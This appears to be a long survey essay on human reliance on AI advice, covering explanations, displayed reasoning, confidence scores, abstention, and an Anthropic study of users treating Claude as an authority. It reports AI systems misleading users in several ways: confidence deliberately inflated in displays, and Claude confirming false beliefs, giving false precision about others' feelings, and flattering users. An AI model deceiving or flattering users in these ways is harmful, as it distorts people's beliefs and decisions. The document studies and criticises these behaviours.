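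Other experiments suggest that the effect depends on the reader and the task. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that misleading explanations made 111 novice medical students less accurate, while correct ones gave no significant benefit. In a 2026 *Nature Medicine* study of skin diagnosis, described in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, accuracy fell most, by about 21%, when the AI was wrong and gave fluent explanations. Experienced physicians held steady, but medical students deferred more to the AI.

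*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that seeing an AI's explanation had almost no effect on participants' accuracy. When the AI's prediction was wrong, participants were right about 34% of the time both before and after they saw the explanation. When the prediction was right, their accuracy fell from 65% to 62%. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate difference between the two cases.

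### Displayed reasoning as a source of authority

Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and users often see these steps or a summary of them. In their paper on perceived superiority and deference, Lack and colleagues argue that this display gives a model authority it has not earned.

Lack and colleagues argue that phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" sound like a person thinking, so readers assume the model understands the problem. People also tend to see machines as precise and objective. A model that displays its reasoning can therefore seem to think like a person but without human error, and readers defer to it. They may then trust it too widely, for example by assuming that a system good at spotting pneumonia on chest scans is good at diagnosis in general. Lack and colleagues conclude that people should be discouraged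 from asking models to give reasons to users.

Several studies cited by Lack and colleagues found that the reasoning a model displays does not always match the process that produced its answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether displayed reasoning makes readers accept more answers. High school graduates saw eight very hard science and mathematics problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, half of which were wrong. They earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right. The study had five groups of 25 participants. The middle column below can be calculated from the other two, apart from rounding.

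| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

The low scores in the last column are consistent with the discrimination gap that Steyvers and colleagues found. Full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by only two, and it led to as many correct judgments as the two-sided explanation. These figures don't fit very well with Palod and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning makes people accept answers regardless of whether they are right, and that only the two-sided explanation really helped. With about 100 judgments of wrong answers per group, none of the differences in the middle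 column is clearly larger than chance would produce. Summaries, which are what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show their users, made little difference.

Participants also rated the full reasoning and the summaries as the least helpful for understanding how the model had reached its answer. This fits poorly with Lack and colleagues' interpretation, since people who thought they were watching a mind at work would presumably find the display informative.

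The central step in their argument remains untested. Palod and colleagues measured acceptance, confidence, trust and helpfulness, but not whether the reasoning made the model seem like a superior mind. Like Kim and Khanna, they told all participants that the answers came from an AI. A persuasive explanation might work by raising readers' opinion of the model, or it might just give them an argument they can't fault. An experimenter could distinguish these by showing the same answer with and without reasoning, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human, and asking readers how competent the source seemed.

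### The case for showing reasoning

A chatbot's reasoning can reveal mistakes that readers can't see in a bare answer. If the steps show that it assumed a patient takes no other drugs, the patient can correct it. Three of the 12 explanations that Kim and colleagues used for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta's explanation put more than two-thirds of South Americans in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People did better on these questions than on those where the explanation for a wrong answer was consistent.

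In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured which mistakes readers notice in an AI's reasoning. They asked each of 800 people to read an AI's reasoning about whether the behaviour in an illustrated scenario was morally acceptable, and to report whether it contained an error. Participants reported an error 69% of the time when the reasoning had a planted contradiction and 66% when it had an invented detail, compared with 16% when it was sound. They reported only 39% of omissions, which were the most common flaw in the models' unaltered reasoning. For example, an explanation that supports taking ibuprofen with warfarin could be consistent and accurate in every sentence but leave out the risk of bleeding.

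In a test of AI moral verdicts, a confident tone reduced the odds that readers would report an error by about 40% compared with a neutral tone. It did not significantly change how much they agreed with the verdicts or trusted the AI. The estimate includes people who read sound reasoning, so the tone may have made readers less willing to complain rather than worse at spotting errors. Moral verdicts are also an unusual test because readers often already have their own opinion.

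Physicians and others who must answer for their decisions may also want reasons. Lack and colleagues reply that doctors prescribe drugs nobody fully understands because clinical trials show that they help, and that AI tools should have to pass similar tests. Such tests are a good way to decide whether to use a tool at all, but they are less helpful to a doctor who needs to know whether the tool is wrong about a particular patient.

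Experts are probably best able to find mistakes in a model's reasoning, but they may not need to see that reasoning. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that clinicians in the skin-diagnosis study did best when they saw only the AI's prediction. They could check it against the image, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about a contract or a drug often has only the chatbot's text to examine.

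## Confidence scores and refusals to advise in decision tools

Some decision tools show a confidence score next to each answer, as a percentage, a label or a colour. A user who cannot check the answers could follow those with high scores and doubt the rest. This works only if right answers tend to get higher scores than wrong ones. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of both reliable and misleading scores.

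### Confident errors and hesitant correct advice

The study's 184 participants tried to solve 20 difficult logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. For every puzzle, they chose an answer, saw a suggestion from a simulated AI, and could then change their answer. They also read a sentence in Italian giving the system's confidence as high, moderate or slight. The researchers scripted the AI to be right on ten puzzles, which made it more accurate than most people, since participants in a pilot study solved only about 26% on their own.

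Fregosi and colleagues counted a suggestion as well calibrated if it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence (eight puzzles), and as miscalibrated if it was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence (seven puzzles). The other five suggestions had medium confidence. This definition is stricter than the usual one because it counts every confident error as miscalibrated, even though a well-calibrated system is wrong on about one in ten of the suggestions it makes with 90% confidence. Every participant saw all the suggestions mixed together, so the experiment compared confidence labels that matched whether a suggestion was right with labels that didn't, rather than a well-calibrated system with a badly calibrated one.

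| | Well-calibrated suggestions | Miscalibrated suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy after seeing the AI | 20 points | 2 points |
| First answer right, AI wrong: ended up wrong | about 12% | about 32% |
| First answer wrong, AI right: stayed wrong | about 35% | about 86% |
| Usefulness (1 to 4) | 2.21 | 2.09 |

The paper gives the two middle rows as ratios. The percentages here assume that each ratio compares answers that ended up wrong with those that ended up right.

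High confidence labels on wrong advice made people more likely to abandon a right answer, but low confidence labels on correct advice did more harm. People rejected most of the correct advice labeled low confidence, and because most first answers were wrong, they had more to gain from good advice than to lose from bad advice. This also explains why accuracy still rose slightly when the labels were reversed.

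Participants rated each suggestion's usefulness without knowing whether it was right. High-confidence suggestions averaged 2.48 and low-confidence ones 1.87, a difference about five times as large as the one between well-calibrated and miscalibrated suggestions. Fregosi and colleagues think people may have sensed the mismatch between confidence and correctness, though the smaller difference suggests they sensed it only faintly, if at all.

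Every participant saw the same puzzles in the same order with the same labels, and only a few puzzles had each combination of label and correctness. Some wrong suggestions may have been more tempting than others. Wrong suggestions with medium confidence misled the fewest people, about 7%, although one would expect a medium label to mislead more than a low one. Part of the gap between 20 points and 2 may therefore reflect differences between the puzzles.

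### Errors with too much confidence and errors with the right amount

In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by showing different groups the same questions and predictions with different displays. Their 272 participants judged whether people in California earned more than $80,000 a year, based on details such as age, education and type of work. Everyone except a control group saw predictions from a model that was right 80% of the time. Participants answered 40 questions for a bonus and learned the correct answer after each one.

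Some participants saw only the model's prediction, and others also learned that the model was 80% accurate. Another group saw a confidence score for each prediction, and the last group saw how accurate the model was for similar individuals. To calculate that accuracy, the researchers trained a simpler model on the main model's mistakes and used it to group similar individuals.

The main model was wrong on eight of the 40 questions. The researchers chose the questions so that four of these errors came with misleadingly high confidence scores and four with suitably low ones. The table gives estimates, calculated from the paper's regression results, for a 37-year-old who got eight of ten practice questions right.

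| Estimated share who followed the AI | Prediction only | Confidence score | Accuracy for similar people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong, figure too high | 85% | 94% | 91% |
| AI wrong, figure suitably low | 61% | 49% | 47% |

Both displays made people accept more of the overconfident errors and fewer of the others. These changes roughly cancelled out, so neither display significantly changed how often people followed the AI when it was wrong. Both displays improved scores because they roughly doubled the odds that people would follow correct advice. Average scores were 78.0% without the AI, 79.0% with the prediction only, 82.5% with confidence scores and 81.5% with the figure for similar people. Someone who copied every prediction would have scored 80%.

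Even without a score, people were much more likely to follow the model's overconfident errors than its other errors. In those cases, the person's details probably pointed both people and the model to the wrong answer. A confidence score may therefore offer the least protection against the errors that people are worst at spotting. How much this matters in practice depends on what share of a model's errors are overconfident, and the researchers set that share at half.

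Behzad and colleagues conclude that the figure for similar people was slightly better than the confidence score at helping users judge when to trust the AI. The difference was not statistically significant, and the group with confidence scores got slightly more questions right.

### Errors that users see and errors that stay hidden

In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) measured how confident errors affect trust when users find out about them. Participants saw 60 questions, each with an AI's answer and a confidence score. They judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgment, and then found out if they were correct. The researchers invented the questions, including one about a painting discovered in a hidden vault, so participants couldn't know or look up the answers and had little besides the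 confidence score to go on.

For the control group, the score was informative throughout. Right answers had scores between 45% and 85%, and wrong ones between 20% and 55%. The best simple rule was to accept any answer with a score above 45%. It would have been right about 91% of the time, and the control group was right 89% of the time. Another group saw ten ordinary questions and then five wrong answers in a row with scores of at least 70%. The remaining 45 questions were ordinary, but this group bet an average of 5 cents on them, compared with 7 cents in the control group. Only 78% of its judgments were correct. Seeing five right answers with very low scores did less damage.

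In a follow-up, the researchers varied the number of confident errors. One error had no clear effect on bets, while three or more lowered them significantly. The bets of people who saw five errors did not recover, averaging 5.4 cents up to the 40th question and 5.3 cents after it. But these people learned to read the scores again, and their judgments improved from 86% correct to 90%, close to the control group's 92%. Confident errors in mathematics also lowered bets on trivia questions, though by less than they lowered bets on mathematics.

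Dhuliawala and colleagues treat the bets as a measure of trust in the AI, but participants could also bet that an answer was wrong. A low bet shows that someone was unsure how to interpret the score, which is not quite the same as thinking poorly of the AI.

These results seem to conflict with those of Jones and colleagues, whose unhelpful chatbot stayed persuasive after four wrong answers when students received no feedback. *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) helps to reconcile them. Participants identified cities in photographs with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The AI's average displayed confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

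Without feedback, only 11 of the 42 people with the overconfident AI noticed that it was overconfident, and the group trusted it about as much as other participants trusted the well-calibrated one. Li and colleagues' measure of wrongly following the AI was 41% with the overconfident AI and 28% with the well-calibrated one. The overconfident AI raised accuracy by 7.2 points, compared with 11.9 for the well-calibrated one. An underconfident AI raised it by only 6.5 points because people rejected too much good advice.

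In a second experiment, the researchers told participants how the AI was miscalibrated and gave them feedback on every practice question. This time 31 of the 42 people with the overconfident AI noticed. They followed it less when it was wrong, but they also lost trust in its predictions and rejected more of its good advice, so their final accuracy did not improve. Because the warning and the feedback came together, the experiment can't show which had the greater effect.

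Confident errors may damage trust only when people discover them, which would reconcile these findings. In Dhuliawala and colleagues' game, participants learned right after each bet whether the AI had been correct. Chatbot users often get no such feedback, so their trust can last through many errors. But discovering errors does not necessarily make people better at choosing which answers to accept, and they may just accept fewer answers, both right and wrong.

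### Tools that decline to advise

A tool can also withhold an answer when its confidence is too low, so the user has no wrong answer to accept. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested how such refusals affect people's response to the advice they do receive in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*.

The 455 participants made eight decisions about personal finance, such as which credit card to choose. Each decision had two good options and two or three clearly worse ones. Participants chose an option, saw advice that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written in advance, and could then change their choice. In one group, the AI advised on every decision. The other group was told that the AI would advise only when it judged that its advice would help, and they saw "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions. Participants in both groups never found out whether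 their choices were good.

Both groups received advice under the same rules on the last two decisions, and the researchers measured how often people switched to the recommended option. They defined experts as the roughly 30% of people who rated their own financial skills highest, whatever their real ability.

| Accepted the advice on the last two decisions | AI always advised | AI sometimes declined |
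|---|---|---|
| People who felt expert | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The difference between the two rows was statistically significant, but the fall among people who did not feel expert was not significant on its own. Among people who did feel expert, the refusals seem to have prevented a decline. When their first choice was poor and the AI always advised, their acceptance fell from 57% early on to 41% later. When the AI sometimes declined to advise, it went from 61% to 67%.

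The researchers chose at random when the AI would decline to advise, and all the advice it gave recommended a good option. The experiment therefore could not test whether refusals filter out errors, and the effect came from how people responded to a selective adviser, not from better advice. This is relevant to authority, which depends on how competent users think they are as well as how competent they think the source is. When the AI always advised, people who felt expert accepted its advice about half as often as everyone else. How expert people felt also predicted their response to the refusals, though the quality of their first choices did not.

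Greater confidence in the AI's recommendations does not seem to explain the effect, since the refusals did not significantly raise experts' confidence. Wolczynski and colleagues suggest instead that people who consider themselves experts get tired of weighing advice against their own opinion. These participants reported less mental effort when the AI sometimes declined to advise, 2.1 rather than 2.6 on a five-point scale. But the paper estimates that this lower effort accounts for only 2.3 percentage points of a 15-point increase, leaving most of it unexplained.

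In real use, a tool would presumably decline to advise when it was likely to be wrong. Whether this reduced harm would depend on how people treated the remaining errors. If people who feel expert accepted wrong advice at the rates in the table, the tool would have to withhold at least 28% of its errors just to keep accepted errors from rising. For everyone else, refusals would reduce accepted errors even if the tool chose badly when to refuse, though people would also lose good advice. An explicit statement that no advice is available also makes people less likely to take silence to mean that nothing is wrong, as the students in the cockpit simulator did with their aid.

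### Displays that overstate confidence on purpose

Many people discount advice that is better than their own judgment. In Gor and colleagues' quiz tournament, some of the strongest teams relied on the AIs too little, while weak teams relied on them too much. A designer might respond by overstating the AI's confidence.

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tried this with questions about paintings, city photographs, sarcasm and income. People alone were right on 64% to 73% of the questions, depending on the task, and the advice was right on 78% to 90%. In earlier data, people had changed their answers after only about half of the suggestions. The researchers trained a small neural network on these data to predict when someone would move and by how much. They then searched for the display that would produce the best final answers:

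> log odds shown = a × true log odds + b

A display that shows the true confidence has a = 1 and b = 0. Raising b to 1 never changes the recommended answer, but it makes a true confidence of 75% appear as 89%, and no suggestion appears with less than 73% confidence.

A simplified example based on the paper shows why this can help. Suppose there are two possible answers, equally likely at the start, and the user and the AI have independent evidence. The user is 70% sure of one answer and the AI is 75% sure of the other, so the AI's answer is right 56% of the time and the user should switch. But this user overvalues their own opinion and switches only if the AI's displayed confidence is at least 10 points higher than theirs. Displaying the accurate 75% would not get the user to switch, but displaying 89% would, raising the user's accuracy in such cases from 44% to 56%.

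The same display harms a user who takes scores at face value. If that user is 85% sure and the AI's true confidence in the other answer is 75%, the user is right 65% of the time and should not switch. When the display shows 89%, the user switches, and their accuracy falls to 35%. Inflated scores therefore make excessive deference worse, even though they can correct for too little.

The inflated scores improved average accuracy on nearly all the tasks. With new participants in Britain, people who saw them did 5.2 points better across two tasks than people who saw the honest ones, with most of the improvement on the painting task. Gains were generally larger where the advice was more accurate. The method may have worked mainly by getting people to follow a better adviser more often. In a further test with about 25 people per group, advice raised accuracy by 19 points with honest scores and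 by about 29 with inflated ones, after an adjustment for people's first answers. It also raised accuracy by about 29 points when every suggestion carried the same very high score, which gave no hint of which ones were doubtful. (The unadjusted gains were 10, 13 and 11 points.)

One objection is that the display is dishonest. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that in their experiments "the AI can mislead the user", and they say the method is not ready for practical use. They gave people no feedback on individual questions and did not study how users adapt over time. Users who did get feedback would eventually notice that answers marked 89% were right only 75% of the time. Dhuliawala and colleagues' results suggest that these users would distrust the scores for a long time, even if the designer went back to honest ones.

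Later experiments do not support exaggerating an AI's confidence as a general policy. In Li and colleagues' study, overstating confidence by 10 points reduced the benefit of the AI's advice, even though most users did not notice. The AI was right only 70% of the time, so pushing people to follow it led them into more errors. Fregosi and colleagues also warn that people may not be able to tell when an AI's confidence does not match its correctness. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) reports that users' confidence in their own answers drifts towards the confidence an AI displays. Where this made users' self-confidence less accurate, they and the AI made worse joint decisions.

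In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025), Nizri, Azaria and colleagues adjusted confidence scores so that people would perceive the true probability. Psychologists have found that people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. By the paper's formula, a stated 90% feels like about 79%, so a tool should show 90% to convey roughly 80%. In experiments on rain forecasts and loan approvals, people's decisions followed the model's predictions more closely with this correction than with calibrated scores alone, though their stated trust did not change. However, the study measured agreement with the predictions, and closer agreement is an improvement only if the predictions are good enough to follow.

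An AI that understates its confidence can also be useful, at least for teaching. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the probability that white blood cells were cancerous. At first, almost half of their estimates were at most 10% or at least 90%, although they classified only about 70% of the cells correctly. They then practised with an AI that was 94% accurate. One group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy. Another saw corrected probabilities, and a third saw only its verdicts. When the novices later worked without the AI, only those who had seen the cautious probabilities were better calibrated, with about a third less calibration error. Their estimates had become less extreme, but they had not learned which cells were harder to judge. They were tested in the same session, so the improvement may not last.

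A display may need to exaggerate a model's confidence to improve live decisions, but understate it to train people to judge for themselves. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* argues that neither purpose justifies misreporting confidence secretly, and that designers should disclose any altered signal and keep the true probability available. A training course could easily do this. In live decisions, disclosure might cancel the benefit, because a user who knows that a displayed 89% means 75% can convert it back and discount the advice as before.

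## Users who treat Claude as an authority

In most experiments so far, researchers chose the questions, knew the right answers and decided what kind of adviser people would get. Ordinary users choose their own questions, and some decide for themselves that a chatbot is wiser than they are. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such users in about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, randomly sampled from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at the time for Anthropic, which makes Claude. When users openly placed Claude above themselves, their conversations more often showed signs that Claude was distorting their beliefs or decisions, though it is much harder to tell whether their deference was the reason.

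### How Claude rated the conversations

To protect users' privacy, the researchers did not read the sampled conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first removed those that looked purely technical or factual and those in which users had malicious aims. That left 110,233 conversations, about 7% of the sample. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated each one on seven scales from "none" to "severe", following written instructions with examples.

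Three of the scales measure the potential for distortion. Reality distortion potential is high when Claude confirms false or unfounded beliefs, such as a user's theory that intelligence agencies are following them. Value judgment distortion potential is high when users hand moral judgments to Claude, for example by repeatedly asking whether they are a good person. Action distortion potential is high when users let Claude make decisions that ought to express their own values, such as what to text a partner. Technical work doesn't count, so under the instructions a student who hands in a paper written by Claude is rated "none" for action distortion if the paper is on science and "mild" if it is on ethics.

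| Potential for distortion | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

These rates, from a summary of the study by Anthropic, are averages over very different subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software.

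The ratings measure only a conversation's potential to distort. For conversations with at least moderate potential, Claude Opus 4.5 also looked for signs of realised distortion, such as a user stating a new false belief or regretting something they had done on Claude's advice. It found realised reality distortion in 0.048% of all conversations (about 720) and realised action distortion in 0.018% (about 270). Some users had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then came back to say "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition. The model found no realised distortion of value judgments.

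The other four scales cover circumstances that might make distortion more likely: the user's vulnerability, emotional attachment to Claude, dependence on it, and authority projection.

### From "you're the expert" to "Master"

Authority projection means that the user explicitly places the AI above themselves.

| Level | What the user does | Example | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Treats Claude as a tool or an equal | Disagrees and explains why | Over 99% |
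| Mild | Defers now and then on a particular subject | "you're the expert on this" | 1 in 175 |
| Moderate | Regularly ranks Claude's judgment above their own | "you know better than me" | 1 in 8,500 |
| Severe | Treats Claude as a master, parent or god | "I submit to your wisdom completely" | 1 in 3,900 |

This measure is narrower than perceived authority. A user who asks for advice 20 times and follows all of it would count as "none" unless they also say that Claude knows better. So would someone who takes ibuprofen with warfarin because they privately think a chatbot knows more medicine than a pharmacist. The instructions do sensibly exclude politeness and stock prompts such as "you are an expert lawyer".

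Authority projection is the only one of the seven scales on which severe cases outnumber moderate ones, which suggests that the severe level captures something other than a stronger form of the moderate level. Sharma and colleagues sorted 539 conversations with moderate or severe authority projection by the role the user gave Claude. The most common role was an expert, mentor or adviser. The second most common was a servant, with the user as master, although such conversations should count as "none" under the instructions. In about 15 to 20 cases, the evidence included phrases like "Problem solved, my master" in code or in Claude's replies, which sounds more like a chatbot addressing its user than the reverse.

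Other conversations involved role-play or sexual games of dominance. The instructions for reality distortion exclude role-play, but those for authority projection do not. Someone who calls Claude "Master" in a game may not especially trust its opinion on drug interactions. But some users evidently saw Claude as an authority, since they asked permission to eat or sleep and took its word on their marriages and money.

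### How distortion rises with authority

Sharma and colleagues found that moderate or severe distortion potential was generally more common in conversations with higher levels of authority projection. The same was true of attachment, dependence and vulnerability, with the steadiest increases for dependence and vulnerability. Among conversations with at least moderate potential, signs of realised distortion also became more common as authority projection increased. Of the four circumstances, authority projection and attachment were most strongly associated with these signs.

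The second result is more relevant to the claim that authority multiplies harm. It excludes harmless conversations and roughly tests whether a risky conversation is more likely to affect a user who looks up to Claude. But the upper levels contain few conversations. The published rates imply about 180 with moderate authority projection and 380 with severe, and only some of those had enough distortion potential to be included.

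These small numbers also limit how much of the total risk explicit authority could explain. Even if all 539 conversations had reality distortion potential, they would make up only about 7% of the 7,200 rated moderate or severe for it. For action distortion, the maximum is about 4%. However much open submission to Claude raises the risk, most risky conversations involve people who express it mildly or not at all. If authority does widespread harm, it must do so mainly through ordinary, unspoken deference, which the scale doesn't measure.

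### False precision

Claude most often risked distorting users' picture of reality by agreeing with them. The next most common risk was false precision, which means giving specifics about things nobody in the conversation could know. Claude told users what other people secretly felt, and gave percentages for how likely those people were to come back and for how much each person was to blame for a quarrel. In one group of conversations, it treated glances, emoji and the timing of texts as proof of love.

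Adding detail to a claim makes it sound more expert but less likely to be true. The rating instructions give the example of a prediction that a man "will break within 7–10 days". If there is a 60% chance that he will get in touch in the next 60 days, and each day is equally likely, the chance that he does so on days seven to ten is only 4%. The narrow prediction is far more likely to be wrong than "he might get in touch this spring", but a user may well find it more convincing.

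Percentages can mislead in a different way. "An 80% chance that she loves you" looks more careful than "she loves you" because it leaves room for doubt. Users of a decision tool can compare its 80% scores with results and learn how often such answers are right. But Claude has heard one side of the story and has no record of successful guesses about this woman's feelings, so its 80% only looks like a measurement.

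False precision is a plausible link between authority and overconfidence, since people may assume that a source that gives an exact figure has some way of knowing it. Sharma and colleagues did not test that link or report whether false precision was more common, or more persuasive, among users who called Claude an authority. The rating instructions also list specific numerical probabilities as a sign of problematic confidence, so a conversation full of them is more likely to rate highly for reality distortion, whatever the user believes afterwards.

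In the warfarin example, the chatbot introduces the error and the user accepts it, but in many of these conversations, users brought the theory themselves, asked Claude to confirm it, and then treated each confirmation as proof. Perceived authority might still do harm here by making users more confident in their own mistake, because agreement carries more weight when it comes from a source they consider wise.

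### Why the correlation is weak evidence of amplification

The same model rated both authority and distortion, using the same transcript and overlapping instructions. The instructions list a user saying "I trust your judgment more than mine" or "Your wisdom exceeds mine" as one sign of severe value judgment distortion, but the authority scale is also meant to detect statements like these. Part of the association for value judgments therefore holds by definition.

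For the other two kinds of distortion, the overlap is less direct. On all of these scales, the classifier's instructions call for higher ratings when the stakes are high and lower ones when the user pushes back. Shared rules like these can create a correlation between otherwise unrelated ratings. For example, the classifier might flag 10% of 1,000 high-stakes conversations for authority and 30% for distortion, but only 2% and 5% of 1,000 low-stakes ones. Even if the two flags were independent within each group, 26% of the conversations flagged for authority across both groups would also be flagged for distortion, compared with 17% of the rest.

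Claude can detect signs of realised distortion only if the user types them out, which raises a similar problem. People who write "you know better than me" may be more inclined to write down whatever they think, including that they believed something or sent the message. Submissive users also tended to report back for their next instructions, which would make their actions more visible than those of someone who took the advice and closed the window.

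The causal order could also be reversed. A user might start calling Claude a guru because it has confirmed their suspicions 30 times. Or a third factor could produce both, since people in the middle of a breakdown or a divorce may be more likely to look for someone to tell them what to do and more likely to form false beliefs, with or without a chatbot. A commenter on *Disempowerment patterns in real world AI usage*, the forum post announcing the study, asked whether the distortions and the circumstances tend to occur together. Sharma and colleagues present each circumstance separately, so it is unclear how much of the association with authority would remain among equally vulnerable users.

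Another commenter suspected that the false positive rate alone could exceed such low rates of severe cases. Sharma and colleagues compared the model's ratings with a human's on 50 conversations, with seven ratings each. The model matched the human exactly 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. That is decent agreement for a subjective task, but 50 conversations are too few to detect an error that occurs once in a thousand. At that rate, the classifier would wrongly label about 110 of the 110,233 screened conversations as severe authority projection, nearly a third of the number it found. Random errors would usually weaken a correlation, but errors that affect both ratings at once, such as mistaking a game for sincere belief, would strengthen it.

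Transcripts also rarely show whether a user was harmed, because each covers one conversation and a user who acts on bad advice may never mention it again. Sharma and colleagues reasonably say that their figures for realised distortion are probably too low. This doesn't tell us whether the measured association with authority is too weak or too strong. The true association is stronger if devoted users are less willing to admit regret, and weaker if they are more likely to report what they did.

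Sharma and colleagues compare users' deference to Claude with a patient's deference to a doctor, which creates a potential for harm that medical ethics tries to limit. They do not claim that deference is harmful in itself. One would expect their results if authority amplified harm, but also if it didn't and the scales overlapped. The experiment by Jones and colleagues, which randomly gave a chatbot a good or bad record, is much better evidence of cause, though it used quiz questions rather than real situations from people's lives. The Claude study could be modestly improved by having one rater judge authority from the first part of each conversation and another judge distortion from the rest. This would show which came first and prevent one rater's reading of the transcript from influencing both scores, but the study would still need to account for users' vulnerability.

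### Higher ratings for risky conversations

Users can rate Claude's replies with a thumbs up or thumbs down, which shares the conversation with Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues applied the same classifiers to more than 500,000 rated conversations from October 2024 to November 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe distortion potential had a higher thumbs-up rate than average for all three kinds of distortion. Developers are therefore unlikely to learn from users' ratings that a conversation is going wrong, which matters if they train models on those ratings.

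The size of the effect is uncertain, partly because of when the conversations took place. Across the whole period, 79.8% of ratings were positive, but the monthly figure rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later. Distortion potential also became more common, especially from about June 2025, so conversations with it came disproportionately from months when users generally rated Claude more highly. From June 2025 onwards, about 83% of ratings were positive, so timing alone could produce a gap of up to three points. Sharma and colleagues found a consistent pattern across subjects, but they compared the conversations with distortion potential to a single average for the whole period.

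In cases of realised distortion, ratings were above average when users had adopted false beliefs and below average when they had acted against their values or judgment. Anthropic describes this as a gap between how users see such conversations at the time and how they experience them afterwards, but much of the difference comes from the definitions. A case counts as realised action distortion only if the user expresses regret or recognises that the action wasn't really their own, and someone who has just written "you made me do stupid things" is unlikely to click thumbs up. Realised reality distortion requires no regret, and most of those users still believed what Claude had told them. The low ratings for realised value judgment distortion are especially uncertain because the researchers found no clear example to check that classifier against.

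The comparison also concerns distortion, not authority, so it does not show that people who look up to Claude are more satisfied with its bad advice. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply. They may have liked the warmth, speed or writing of the reply they got and put up with the rest.

### Wisdom and moral expertise

In the conversations about values, users nearly always asked for a verdict, such as whether they were wrong, whether a partner was manipulative, or whether they owed a parent anything. Claude often judged somebody's character, using words such as "toxic" or "narcissistic", and users rarely objected. A user in one group of conversations about family conflicts told Claude "you're better at the moral math", and some users cut off relatives after hearing Claude's opinion of them.

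Such users may not be unusual in thinking well of a chatbot's moral advice. Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, asked Americans to rate advice from GPT-4o and from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Participants rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. The ratings don't show that people would give up their own opinion for the model's, and a rating of "correct" can mean little more than that the reader agreed.

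An older experiment did measure influence. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, found that an early version of ChatGPT sometimes argued for and sometimes against sacrificing one person to save five. They showed people one of these arguments before asking for their own judgment, and the judgments shifted towards that argument, even when people knew it came from a chatbot. Yet 80% said they would have reached the same judgment without the advice. A scale that depends on explicit statements of deference would miss people who don't notice that they have been influenced.

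The effect of advice on judgment need not come from authority, since a good argument can persuade people whoever makes it. Authority may not explain more recent findings either. Sharma and colleagues cite an experiment by Cheng and colleagues (2025) in which people discussed real conflicts from their lives with a flattering chatbot and became less willing to make amends. They may have thought the chatbot was wise, or just enjoyed hearing that they were right.

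### Calibration without an answer key

Checking whether a model is well calibrated requires counting its right answers. This is easy for trivia and possible for most medical questions, but it is unclear what counts as a right answer to a personal question such as "should I leave him?"

In Sharma and colleagues' framework, values are personal, so a judgment is distorted if it departs from what the user deeply cares about. The same advice could therefore be right for one person and wrong for another with an identical marriage. A transcript seldom shows what someone deeply cares about, so the study measures potential rather than actual distortion. Users may also be unsure what they care about, or may change their minds for good reasons during the conversation.

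Later regret might serve as an imperfect substitute, because advice can change the standard by which people judge it. If users regretted only one in ten of the decisions that a model had recommended with 90% confidence, that would be some evidence in the model's favour. But a woman who leaves her husband because Claude called him a narcissist may go on seeing him that way and never regret it, whether or not he was one. Users who defer more completely would express less regret, which would make the model look better calibrated.

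Agreement with other people is no better as a standard, since ethicists disagree with one another and a majority of the public can be wrong. The best argument for deferring is Raz's, that people should follow a source that makes fewer mistakes than they do. The lack of a standard undermines this argument too, because on moral questions neither the user nor the developer has an agreed way to count the mistakes. People who call Claude wise have no track record to go on, so they may be responding to its fluency, its patience or its agreement with them.

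Separating factual claims from moral ones removes some of the problem. Factual questions, such as whether a husband has hidden debts or will turn up to counselling next week, have answers that the user may eventually learn. Much of the overconfidence in the Claude conversations concerned factual claims, especially about what other people thought and felt. A model could state its uncertainty about these claims and leave the user to decide how much they matter.

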